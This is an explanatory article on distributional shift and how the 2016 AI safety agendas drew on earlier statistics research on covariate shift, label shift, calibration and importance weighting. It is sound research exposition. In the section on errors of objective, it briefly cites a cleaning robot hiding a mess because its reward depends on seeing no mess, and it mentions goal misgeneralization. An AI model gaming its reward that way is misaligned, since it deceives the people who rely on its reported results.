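# Distributional shift in the AI safety agendas of 2016 and its debt to older research

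## What it means for data to change between training and use

Distributional shift is any difference between the data a machine learning system learns from and the data it receives in use. A system that did well in its developers' tests can do badly after such a change, often with no sign of the failure in its output. In 2016 two research agendas, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei and others and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Jessica Taylor and others, made the problem part of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent accidents and other harm from AI systems. Statisticians and machine learning researchers had already worked on the same problem for decades under other names.

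Suppose developers train a speech-to-text program on recordings from quiet rooms, adjusting it until its output matches the correct transcripts. It then correctly transcribes 95 in 100 new recordings from the same rooms. But when someone dictates a message on a busy street, engines and other voices cover parts of the speech. The program, which can only output text, produces a fluent sentence that the speaker never said.

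### Risk, and what a test measures

Let x stand for an input, here a recording, and y for the correct output, here the transcript. The distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input and output in the setting where the developers collected their data. A loss function L(y, f(x)) puts a number on the damage when the program f returns f(x) and the right answer is y. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of f is its average loss over the whole distribution:

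R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) point out in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* that, with the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the probability of an error.

Nobody can compute this integral, because nobody knows p, so developers work with samples instead. They choose f so that its average loss on the training examples is low, then estimate the risk from its average loss on examples they held back. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) state in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that this estimate assumes the training and held-out examples are separate samples from the same distribution. When that assumption holds, the method works very well. With 10,000 independent held-out recordings and an error rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.2 percentage points.

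Recordings from the street have their own distribution, q. The user cares about the average loss under q, but the held-out recordings came from p. Suppose that 40% of the recordings in use contain street noise absent from the quiet rooms, and that the other 60% are just like the training data. The error rate in use is then 0.6 times 5%, plus 0.4 times the error rate on street noise. The test fixes the first term at 3% but gives no information about the second, so the total may be anywhere from 3% to 43%. Ten times as many recordings from the same quiet rooms would make the 3% more precise but would not narrow the range. If all use happens on the street, the test result no longer enters the calculation.

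Textbook methods nevertheless assume that p and q are identical. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) remark on this in the preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the volume that gave the older field its name.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The joint distribution p(x, y) of an input x and an output y can be factored as p(y|x) p(x) or as p(x|y) p(y). Here p(y|x) is the probability of the output given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of the input given the output. Researchers sort shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same.

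Covariate shift changes the inputs and leaves the relation of output to input alone:

q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x)

Amos Storkey, who wrote the opening chapter of the 2009 volume, imagines a model that predicts from people's recent smoking habits (x) whether they will have lung cancer in five years (y). A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk to someone who still smokes twenty a day. A model with the right probability for every level of smoking therefore needs no change, and Storkey concludes that covariate shift as such does it no harm. Covariate shift is a problem for models too simple to be right everywhere. For example, a straight line fitted by least squares to the curve y = x², with training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, is y = x − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6 in that range. At x = 3 the line gives 2.83, but the true value is 9.

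Shai Ben-David, in the closing discussion of the same volume, thinks that the covariate shift assumption guarantees less than it seems to. Suppose that every training input has the label 1, and that the inputs in use come from a different region where the label is always 0. One fixed rule covers both regions, so the case counts as covariate shift, but no one could have learned from the training data that the label is 0 in the second region. He argues that the assumption has content only when combined with some restriction on the rule, for instance that a linear function approximates it well.

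Label shift, which the older literature calls prior probability shift, changes how common each output is:

q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y)

Now suppose the model uses a scan to diagnose a cancer that the patient already has. A shadow appears on the scans of 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without. The developers train the model at a specialist clinic where half the patients have cancer, so 90% of patients with a shadow have it. A general practice then adopts the model, and 100 of its 10,000 patients have cancer. The shadow appears in 90 of these and in 990 of the other 9,900, so only 90 of the 1,080 patients with a shadow, or one in twelve, have cancer. Cancer looks the same on a scan as it did at the clinic, but a patient with a shadow now probably doesn't have it. Storkey calls this easy to correct if the new rate of cancer is known, because it can replace the old rate in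 Bayes's rule. Otherwise, the practice has to infer the rate from the scans that come in.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues link each of these types of shift to a direction of causation. Smoking causes cancer, so a change in smoking habits is covariate shift. A change in the cancer rate is label shift, because cancer causes the shadow.

In concept drift the relation itself changes:

q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), while q(x) = p(x)

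Manufacturers might alter their cigarettes so that smoking twenty a day carries a different risk, or pathologists might revise which growths count as cancer, while people smoke as before and the scans look the same. Checking the inputs alone cannot reveal such a change; detecting it requires new cases with known outcomes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who prefer the name concept shift, rank it as the hardest type of shift that anyone had tackled by then. They describe shifts in which both factors change at once as "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

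Developers often cause shift by the way they collect data, a problem statisticians call sample selection bias. A hospital that picks its training cases at random produces no shift. If it mostly enrols heavy smokers, whatever their health, it may produce covariate shift. If it enrols confirmed cancer patients at a higher rate than everyone else, it may produce label shift. Other shifts come from the passage of time, a move to another place, or an opponent. Spammers, for example, rewrite their messages to get past the filter, which can cause any type of shift.

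### Confidence, calibration and abstention

A recognizer that failed on the street would do less damage if it marked its output as doubtful. Many models attach a probability to each answer, which users read as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated when this confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. But this frequency, like risk, is an average over a distribution, so a model that is calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another.

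A small calculation shows how badly calibration can fail. Suppose that a little noise got into the quiet rooms after all. The recognizer gives 90% confidence to 1,000 of the held-out recordings, of which 960 are quiet and 40 have a lorry passing outside. It gets 888 of the quiet ones right (92.5%) and 12 of the noisy ones (30%), or 900 in all, so it is perfectly calibrated at this level of confidence. On the street, 1,000 recordings that receive the same 90% confidence include 200 quiet ones and 800 noisy ones. If its success rate on each kind is unchanged, the recognizer gets 185 of the quiet ones and 240 of the noisy ones right, which is an accuracy of only 42.5%.

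Only the proportions of the two kinds of recording have changed, which is covariate shift. The recognizer is the same, and each kind of recording is as hard as before. The lung scans show the same effect under label shift, since a model that assigns every shadow a probability of 90% is calibrated at the clinic but right one time in twelve at the general practice. A silent failure is an error that a system makes with high confidence, so that nothing signals it. The recognizer makes 575 of these on the street recordings, compared with 100 on the held-out recordings.

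Abstention means that a system declines to answer, or asks a human, instead of predicting. The simplest rule is a threshold on confidence. If a wrong transcript carries a penalty of 10 points and a request to repeat the sentence carries a penalty of 2, answering has the lower expected penalty whenever the probability of error is below 20%. The developers therefore let the recognizer answer at any confidence above 80%. In the quiet rooms, its answers at 90% confidence carry an average penalty of 1 point, half the penalty for asking. On the street, the threshold is still correct, but the recognizer's confidence figures are too high, so it answers on all 1,000 recordings, with an average penalty of 5.75 points, nearly three times the penalty for asking.

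Deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, also have this problem. Mohseni and colleagues report that the networks' prediction probabilities do not fully represent uncertainty, so a network may fail without any warning. One response is to add a separate check for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those that are very unlikely under the training distribution or absent from it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, write that when such a check raises an alarm, the system may call in a human or switch to a safe fallback.

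### How the names arose

The problem is older than most of its names. The economist James Heckman proposed a remedy for sample selection bias in 1974, and the journal *Machine Learning* gave concept drift a special issue in 1998. "Covariate shift" dates from Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. "Covariate" is the statisticians' word for an input variable. Shimodaira was thinking of sample surveys and designed experiments, where the people or conditions observed differ from the whole population, and he proposed weighting the observations to correct for this. He later recalled that the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari asked at a workshop in Tokyo why anyone called it covariate shift, and that he answered that he had come up with the term for his paper's title. He added that statisticians had long known the general subject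 as incomplete data or selection bias, that covariate shift was only a special form of it, and that he had moved on to other work partly because he lacked a good application.

Machine learning researchers supplied the applications, such as spam filters and land mine detection. In 2006 four of them organized a workshop on the topic at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, which led to the 2009 volume. In it, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues define dataset shift as any case in which the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and test. The 2016 agendas later called this distributional shift. Storkey's chapter sorts the cases into six kinds. David Corfield's chapter connects the subject to the much older philosophical question of what justifies applying past experience to a new time or place.

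Agreement on terms came more slowly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found the same idea published as "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points", and called the confusion a disservice to the field because it made the literature hard to search. Nitesh Chawla, a co-author, had himself co-written a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which most others held constant. The group proposed using "dataset shift" for the whole subject and giving each type a formula, though the formula for prior probability shift in their concluding summary contradicts the definition in the body of the paper. By then the field had produced enough work to need standard terms, most of it in the preceding eight years. In 2013 the University of Granada accepted Moreno-Torres's doctoral thesis, *Dataset shift in classification*, on the field's terminology, benchmarks and methods.

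The formulas have changed less than the names. Hodge and colleagues (2025) define covariate, label and concept shift just as above. Their example of covariate shift is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. They illustrate label shift with a new class appearing among the old ones, an extreme case in which p(y) rises from zero for an output absent from the training data. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) give Shimodaira's condition almost unchanged but call it "individual selection bias".

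## How the 2016 agendas stated the problem

In 2016 AI researchers disagreed about whether to discuss long-term risks from AI at all. Conn (2016) reports that speakers at the four White House symposia on AI she watched that summer often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. She describes the symposia in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that funds AI safety research.

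In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked for problems whose study would help with both short-term and long-term risks. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. They focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. Public debate about accidents focused on extreme cases, such as a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen objective, which they thought made it needlessly speculative. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the June 2016 blog post announcing the paper, Olah wrote that safety concerns needed grounding in real machine learning research.

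One of the six, Jacob Steinhardt, had already described distributional shift as a safety problem in 2015, when he was a doctoral student. In his essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, he argued that AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge and also needs precautions that no bridge needs, but he treated distributional shift as an ordinary engineering problem. He called machine learning models "fragile" because their performance can become arbitrarily poor when the distribution changes. He cited a 2006 result by Daumé and Marcu, in which a program that labels names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked much the same. He also called the models "poorly understood", since researchers knew of almost no practical conditions under which a model trained in one situation would work in another. Research on transfer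 learning and domain adaptation, which tries to carry a model over to new data, addressed part of this, but he thought it was underdeveloped. Amodei and colleagues credit informal postings by Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, another of the six, with inspiring parts of their paper.

### Performing well and recognizing failure

Amodei and colleagues call the training distribution p₀ and the distribution in use p*, which correspond to p and q in the speech example above. They assume that developers have plenty of labelled data from p₀ and little or none from p*. They want a model trained on p₀ to often perform well on p*, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. For simplicity, they leave aside other versions of the problem, such as one in which a system keeps learning while the relation between inputs and outputs changes over time.

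A system can do one of these things without the other. The recognizer described above was right on 42.5% of the street recordings to which it gave 90% confidence. If it had given them 42.5% confidence, its transcripts would have been no better, but it would have asked the speaker to repeat every sentence, and its average penalty would have been 2 points instead of 5.75. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed "robustness" (withstanding hazards) and "monitoring" (identifying them) as separate problems. Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both papers.

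*Concrete Problems* does not quantify "often" or limit how far p* may be from p₀. Ben-David's example of a new region with the opposite label shows that nobody can guarantee good performance without such a limit. Recognizing failure is a more realistic aim, because a system that can predict nothing about p* may still be able to report that its error rate is likely to be high. Amodei and colleagues make this point, and most of their examples are silent failures.

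"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" introduces the problem by comparing machines with people. Anyone who flies a plane or looks after children for the first time will make mistakes, so it is important to recognize one's own ignorance. Machine learning systems often fail to do this. Some of the paper's authors had trained speech recognizers on clean recordings and seen them make confident errors on noisy ones. A medical classifier might be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that the case is never flagged for human review. An agent managing a power grid might wrongly but confidently perceive that a region is short of power, conclude that an overload is unlikely, and overload the grid. An agent that doubted its reading could check it before acting.

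Distributional shift can also affect safeguards. Suppose a robot uses its vision system to check that a route is clear before it moves. Its planner picks a blocked route once in 100 times, and the check misses a blocked route once in 100 times. If the two errors are independent, the robot hits something once in 10,000 times. But if both the planner and the check learned from pictures taken in good light, darkness may cause both to fail on the same routes, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 no longer holds. Amodei and colleagues warn that such checks can fail "silently and unpredictably" on data unlike the training data.

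"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional cleaning robot as its running example. In the overview, the robot learns to clean an office and its methods prove dangerous on a factory floor. The section on distributional shift reverses the settings, and harsh cleaning materials that worked on factory floors do damage in an office. The office may also contain pets, which the robot has never seen before and tries to wash with soap.

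A system that recognizes it is out of distribution could ask a human for help, but there may be no time, and when the output is complicated it may not be clear what to ask. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* focuses more on agents that can find things out for themselves. An agent in a noisy room could move closer to the speaker, and one that is unsure about a chemical reaction could try it under controlled conditions first. As far as its authors knew, hardly anyone had explored this. For a first experiment, the paper suggests training a speech recognizer on a standard dataset so that it stays calibrated on noisy and accented speech, without getting worse on the original data. It need not transcribe the new speech well, so the experiment tests whether a system recognizes its failures.

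### Errors of belief and errors of objective

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. Sometimes the objective is wrong, as when a robot knocks over a vase because its objective covers only cleaning, or hides a mess because its reward depends on seeing no mess. Sometimes the designer has the right objective but cannot practically check it often. Distributional shift is a third kind of problem, in which the designer has specified the correct objective and the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs, but it decides badly because its training data were insufficient or poorly chosen, or because its model is too simple.

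Safe exploration, the problem of how a system can try things out without doing damage, falls in the same group. The abstract describes the group as undesirable behavior "during the learning process". This fits safe exploration, since a robot might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while it is still learning to mop. It does not fit distributional shift as the paper defines it, because the model has finished learning from p₀ before it is used on p*, so the harm occurs in use even though its cause lies in training.

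The power grid example fits the description in terms of beliefs because the agent has the right objective, keeping every region supplied, but is wrong about how much power one region has. The pet example is harder to classify. A robot might correctly identify a dog and still wash it with soap if nothing in its training showed that people would object. This could be described as a false belief about what needs cleaning or as a failure to learn what the designers wanted. The scheme also has no obvious place for goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with a correct signal stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

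The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had mostly studied the theory of very advanced AI, started from the question of what people want. In a 2016 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor explained why the institute had turned to machine learning. She said that future systems with general intelligence might well resemble present machine learning systems, and she wanted to know how to make such systems reliably act as intended.

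In July 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues published the resulting agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which lists eight research topics, starting with inductive ambiguity identification. They argue that human values are complex and depend on context, so a system will have to learn them from experience of outcomes that people like or dislike. The system will then meet outcomes it cannot judge from this experience, and it needs to recognize them and consult a human. They state the technical task for classifiers in general, which should notify their users when the training data leave the classification of a new case highly underdetermined.

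On this view, the pet is a standard case of ambiguous training data. The data fit both "wash everything dirty" and "wash everything dirty except animals", so the robot should ask its owners which rule they mean.

### The tank story

Taylor and colleagues illustrate inductive ambiguity with a "classic parable" from Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992). In the parable, the US Army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It worked so well after so little training that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones, because all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one.

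The story of a neural network that was trained to detect tanks but learned an irrelevant clue is probably untrue. The essayist Gwern Branwen collected many versions of it for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011) and reached that conclusion because they contradict one another and almost never give a source. Mateos (2017), drawing on the essay's abstract, reports that the versions go back to 1992 and that there are two related anecdotes from the 1960s. In the version that *Detecting Tanks* reproduces, the network had to tell pictures of camouflaged tanks from pictures of empty forest, the tank pictures were the cloudy ones, and the Pentagon discovered the failure when it ran its own tests. In another version in Branwen's collection, the clue was not the weather but a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled, about fifty years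 after the event, that he had suggested after a talk that a network might be telling bright pictures from dim ones. Even if his memory was accurate, his suggestion was only a guess about the network.

Taylor and colleagues gave a better-sourced example in a footnote. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, told them in 2016 about microscope slides that his laboratory had made years before. The laboratory had prepared the slides for each type of bug on a different day, and the size of the air bubbles in the slides varied from day to day. A classifier learned to identify the bugs from the bubbles with remarkable accuracy. This is still an anecdote from a conversation, but Dietterich's own laboratory did the work.

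The logic of the tank story holds whether or not the story is true. Suppose the training set has 50 pictures of Soviet tanks taken on a sunny day and 50 of American tanks taken on a cloudy day. A rule based on the tank's shape fits all 100 pictures, and so does a rule based on brightness. Both fit any number of held-out pictures from the same two days, so an ordinary test cannot tell them apart. If half of each army's tanks appear in sunshine when the system is in use, the brightness rule is right only half the time. A system that kept both rules and asked a human whenever they disagreed would ask about half the pictures and make no errors.

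Taylor and colleagues want something close to this last result. They seek guarantees that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period, as in the KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning framework. A method whose set of plausible answers contains the right one 95% of the time is not enough for them, since even one error could be very bad. Their standard is much stricter than the "often performs well" of *Concrete Problems*, but it applies to the system's mistakes, which the system can avoid by asking for guidance, as long as it asks only when necessary.

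### Whether the two problems are the same

Taylor and colleagues say their framing differs only slightly from Amodei and colleagues' and that "the underlying technical challenge is the same". The two groups knew each other's thinking. Conversations with Christiano inspired some of MIRI's topics, and Amodei and colleagues thank Jessica Taylor for helpful discussions.

The claim is right for the tank pictures. Amodei and colleagues would say the distribution changed, because tanks and weather are no longer correlated, while Taylor and colleagues would say the training data fitted two rules. A system that recognized the unfamiliar combinations would satisfy both groups.

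Some distributional shifts work differently. None of the scans at the general practice were unfamiliar to the cancer model that failed there, and the clinic's scans left little doubt about what a shadow meant at the clinic. A system could detect the problem only by comparing many scans, since half of those at the clinic showed a shadow and only 10.8% of those at the practice did. Amodei and colleagues include such shifts in their problem, but a search for ambiguous cases would miss them.

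Ambiguity can also exist without any shift. If Soviet tanks always appeared in sunshine, the brightness rule would keep working, and the network's users would have no reason to care which rule it had learned. Taylor and colleagues care which rule a system learns because they expect a capable system's environment to contain patterns absent from its training data. The system itself may cause the change. In their example, the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones.

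### Parts of the world that no model covers

Two researchers from mainstream machine learning had presented agendas of their own a few months earlier. Kush Varshney of IBM wrote his in January 2016, and Dietterich gave his in February as his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), the published version of the address, mentions a poker match from 2017, so it is not an exact record of the talk. These agendas had some connection to the safety debate, since the Future of Life Institute supported Dietterich's work and Christiano's under the same grant program.

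Dietterich worries that people will soon use AI where errors can kill, as in self-driving cars and surgery. He wants such systems to cope with operators' mistakes, badly specified goals and cyberattacks, but his address is about errors in a system's model of the world and things the model omits. He calls these known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The system represents its uncertainty about known unknowns, such as which disease a patient has, while unknown unknowns are missing from its model entirely. No model can be complete. For example, nobody can list everything that must be true for a car to start, including that there is no potato in the tail pipe. A larger model also needs more training data.

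Dietterich has four ideas for known unknowns, and all of them amount to planning against an adversary with limited power. The first is robust optimization, in which the adversary can change the numbers in a planning problem up to a total limit, and the planner chooses the solution that does best in the worst case. The second is regularization, the usual penalty on complicated models, which is equivalent to robust optimization for one type of linear classifier. The third is to judge a plan by its worst outcomes. In his example, a plan chosen this way raises the average of the worst 10% of outcomes from 3.06 to 3.94, but gives up some of the best ones. Chow and colleagues had proved that such a plan is also the best defence against an adversary who can make any course of events up to ten times as likely as the model says. The fourth is to reason with a set of probability distributions instead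 of one. All four methods require the designer to decide in advance how wrong the model might be, and they don't protect against errors outside that range.

Distributional shift falls under what Dietterich calls unknown unknowns, and his first idea for handling them is to detect when a model fails. His group had trained a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 groups, and it did well on a separate test set. But real samples from a stream also contain leaves, twigs and other animals. The system had to assign every image to one of its 54 groups, so it would label a twig as an insect. The group tried having it abstain when its confidence was low. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the foreign objects.

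A separate detector for unusual inputs did better, but not well enough, in a test where it had to recognize the printed letters A and B and reject the rest of the alphabet. To let through fewer than 5% of the other letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. Dietterich adds that detection becomes easier if one can wait. A program can compare its latest inputs with a batch of earlier ones and raise an alarm when the two groups differ, though by then it has already processed the new inputs. The general practice needs this kind of comparison, because 50 scans there would show about 5 shadows, compared with about 25 at the clinic.

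Dietterich's other ideas for unknown unknowns aim at systems that fail less often:

- Causal models can carry over to new situations better than models that rely on correlation, as long as the causal variables stay the same.
- A portfolio combines several methods so that one can succeed where another fails. SATzilla, a program that chooses among solvers for logic problems, solved 92% of a set on which the best single solver managed 80%. But a logic solver can tell when it has found a solution, and Dietterich notes that combinations of machine learning models have no such knowledge.
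- Designers can expand the model with more facts about the world, although every addition may bring in an error.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, draws on safety engineering and defines safety as reducing both the risk of harm and the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), a longer paper from October, keeps this definition. In the earlier paper, Varshney identifies two dangers in the standard method of minimizing average loss. The first is that the training data may come from a different distribution than the data in use, and if nobody knows how the two differ, the established corrections for covariate shift do not apply. The second is that, even when the distributions match, some kinds of input may be so rare that the training set contains none, so the model's behavior on them depends on its built-in assumptions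 and not on evidence. This second danger, which Varshney described six months before MIRI's agenda, is inductive ambiguity without distributional shift.

Varshney also explains why low confidence can be a poor criterion for deciding when to abstain. Many classifiers are least confident near the boundary between two classes. That makes sense where the training data are dense and the classes overlap. In a region without training data, the position of the boundary is a guess, so a classifier can be highly confident about an input far from the boundary without good reason. Given this argument, Dietterich's trouble with twigs and leaves is to be expected. Varshney would send every input with a rare combination of features to a human.

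He borrows his remedies from engineering. Designers can remove a hazard, as when they fill an airship with something other than hydrogen. In machine learning, this means using interpretable models and inputs that are causally connected to the outcome, even if the model is then less accurate on the training distribution. Designers can also add a safety margin by keeping a model's risk close to the best achievable under every distribution they consider possible. They can let the system abstain, or rely on procedures around it, such as audits and open data. He thinks these measures matter for decisions such as diagnosis and sentencing, and much less for uses such as speech transcription, the task that Amodei and colleagues chose for their experiment.

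The table sets the four agendas side by side in order of their first appearance.

| Agenda | What the authors assume | What they ask of a system | What they propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varshney, January 2016 | Training data may come from the wrong distribution, in ways nobody knows, or may lack rare cases | Low risk of harm and little uncertainty about harm | Interpretable and causal models, safety margins, abstention, audits and open data |
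| Dietterich, February 2016 (printed 2017) | No model of the world is complete | Robust behavior under model errors and under conditions outside the model | Eight ideas, from optimization against an adversary to detectors for unusual inputs, causal models and portfolios |
| Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | The objective is correct; p* differs from p₀; labels from p* are scarce or absent | Often perform well on p*, and know when performance is bad | Statistical methods that need weaker assumptions, training on several distributions, cautious action, questions to humans, and a calibrated speech recognizer as a first experiment |
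| Taylor and colleagues, July 2016 | Systems must learn what people want from data that fit several rules; future systems will be far more capable | Recognize ambiguous cases, ask only when necessary, and eventually make no significant mistakes | Better Bayesian classifiers, and forms of active learning (where the system chooses which cases to ask about) that work with richer models and weaker assumptions |

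## The earlier results the agendas cited

In the section of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues mainly review results from statistics, econometrics and machine learning, and give their opinion on how far each could make a system safe. They propose few new methods. They arrange the results by how much each one assumes. Some need a well-specified model, meaning that the model family contains the true rule. Others need only a partially specified model, which makes assumptions about some aspects of the data and none about the rest. Developers can also train a model on many distributions and hope that it performs well on a new one.

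### Importance weighting

The review starts with Shimodaira's weighting method. The risk in use is the average loss under p*, the agenda's name for the distribution in use. Multiplying and dividing by p₀(x), the probability of x in training, turns it into an average under p₀:

R*(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p*(y|x) p*(x) dx dy = ∫ [p*(x)/p₀(x)] L(y, f(x)) p₀(y|x) p₀(x) dx dy

The second form also replaces p*(y|x) with p₀(y|x), which is correct only under covariate shift. Each training example is then weighted by w(x) = p*(x)/p₀(x). Developers who know these weights can estimate the error on p* from labelled data drawn only from p₀, or retrain the model to do well on p*.

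Of the 1,000 held-out recordings to which the speech recognizer gave 90% confidence, 96% were quiet and 4% had a lorry passing outside. On the street the shares were 20% and 80%. A quiet recording therefore gets a weight of 0.20/0.96, or about 0.21, and a noisy one gets 0.80/0.04, or 20. The 888 quiet recordings that the recognizer got right count as 185, and the 12 noisy ones count as 240. The total is 425 right answers in 1,000, which matches the true street accuracy of 42.5%, and calculating it requires no transcripts of street recordings.

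But more than half of that total comes from 12 recordings. Two more correct answers among the noisy recordings would have raised the estimate to 46.5%. Statisticians express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, which is the number of examples divided by the average squared weight. Here the 1,000 recordings have an effective sample size of about 62.

The loss grows very fast with the size of the shift. Suppose p₀ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and p* is the same except that its mean is m. The weight is then exp(mx − m²/2), and its average square under p₀ is exp(m²). As a result, 10,000 training examples are worth about 3,679 at m = 1, 183 at m = 2, and 1 at m = 3. When m = 3, half of the inputs in use lie above 3, but only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 training inputs do. Real inputs have many features, and small shifts add up. If each of 1,000 independent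 features moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average squared weight is exp(10), and 10,000 examples are worth less than one. If p* has the same mean as p₀ but at least twice the variance, the average squared weight is infinite. Amodei and colleagues conclude that the method works only when p₀ and p* are close together.

Developers also have to know the weights. Liu and colleagues note that exact formulas for the two distributions are often unavailable for complex data, so later methods get their weights in other ways. In one, Just Train Twice, developers first train a simple model, then train the final model with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Developers still use the original weights to estimate how well a deployed model performs when no labels are available. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this use and adds that methods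 for the task commonly assume that p(y|x) is unchanged.

### Well-specified models

Weighting is unnecessary if the model family contains the true rule, because the same member of the family is then best under both distributions. The straight line fitted to y = x² failed at x = 3 because no straight line can match the curve everywhere, whereas a quadratic can. The quadratic's only error comes from having limited data, and statisticians know how to estimate that error. With 100 training points spread evenly between 0 and 1, and noise in y with a standard deviation of 0.1, the fitted quadratic has a standard error of about 0.015 at x = 0.5 and 0.83 at x = 3. A system could therefore give its answer at x = 3 and warn that it is much less certain.

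Amodei and colleagues object that models in practice are often misspecified. One remedy they consider is a very flexible family, such as large neural networks or even the set of all computer programs. But a finite amount of data can identify only programs up to a certain length, and the program that describes nature may be longer. Flexibility also makes predictions far from the data less certain. If the developers in the example also allow cubic curves, the standard error at x = 3, where the true value is 9, rises from 0.83 to about 8. For neural networks, the agenda suggests studying whether this kind of uncertainty can be measured with the bootstrap, which retrains a model on resampled data and compares the results.

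### Why covariate shift is untestable

Both methods assume covariate shift, and unlabelled data from p* cannot show whether that assumption holds. If manufacturers altered their cigarettes, a survey of how much people smoke would still give the same weights and estimated error, however wrong the model had become. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, make the general point that without some assumption, p*(y|x) could be anything, because nobody observes it.

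Amodei and colleagues call the assumption very strong, but they worry more that it is untestable, which could lead to silent failures. An engineer can build an alarm for a condition that leaves traces in the data, but an alarm based on importance weights would not detect a change in p(y|x). A few hundred labelled cases from p* would test the assumption, but the agenda assumes that developers have few or none, and in the smoking example the labels take five years to arrive.

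Other assumptions, such as label shift, which the agenda mentions, are easier to test. Under label shift, the shadow rates stay at the earlier 90% for patients with cancer and 10% for the others, so if a share π of patients has cancer, shadows should appear on a share 0.1 + 0.8π of all scans. The general practice sees them on 10.8% of its scans and can infer that π is 1% without any confirmed diagnoses. If it saw them on only 5%, no value of π would fit, and it would know that the assumption was false.

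But this inference is sensitive to small errors in the assumed rates. Suppose the practice has an older scanner, which produces shadows for 12% of healthy patients instead of 10%. Shadows then appear on 12.8% of scans, and the practice, still assuming 10%, infers a cancer rate of 3.5%, more than three times the true one. The agenda cites five papers on a similar weakness in semi-supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled and unlabelled data together. Semi-supervised methods that model how the inputs arise can do very badly when the model is wrong.

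### Partially specified models

If nobody can write down a fully correct model, developers can try to assume only what they need. The agenda's example is a linear regression:

y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + v, where E[v|x] = 0

Here ⟨w*, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the inputs and v is noise. The noise must average zero at every x, but it may otherwise have any distribution, and it may be larger at some inputs than at others. It follows that

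E[x(y − ⟨w*, x⟩)] = 0

An equation like this, which sets an average over the data to zero, is called a moment condition. It consists of one linear equation for each unknown weight, so developers can replace the expectation with the sample average and solve for w*, unless some inputs duplicate others. The same w* minimizes the squared error under any distribution of x, because ⟨w*, x⟩ is the correct mean of y for every x.

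The example assumes less than covariate shift does, since only the mean of y given x has to stay the same. Doubling the noise, for instance, would not affect w*. But a change in the mean, like any other change in p(y|x), can't be detected without labels. The regression therefore drops the assumptions about noise but keeps the one that troubled Amodei and colleagues most.

Economists developed this approach because their theories describe how quantities are related but provide little information about the noise. In 1949, Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed how to estimate one equation of an economic system without a detailed model of the others, a method called limited-information maximum likelihood. Denis Sargan's papers of 1958 and 1959 deal with instrumental variables, which help when the noise is correlated with the input. For example, the price of coffee affects sales, but high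 demand also raises the price, so a plain regression of sales on price gives the wrong slope. A frost in the growing region can serve as an instrument because it raises the price without changing how much coffee people want. If frosts raise the price by 2 dollars and reduce sales by 6 tonnes, each extra dollar reduces sales by 3 tonnes. Lars Peter Hansen's generalized method of moments (1982) covers such cases in one framework. It also allows more conditions than unknowns, in which case the data can contradict the assumptions.

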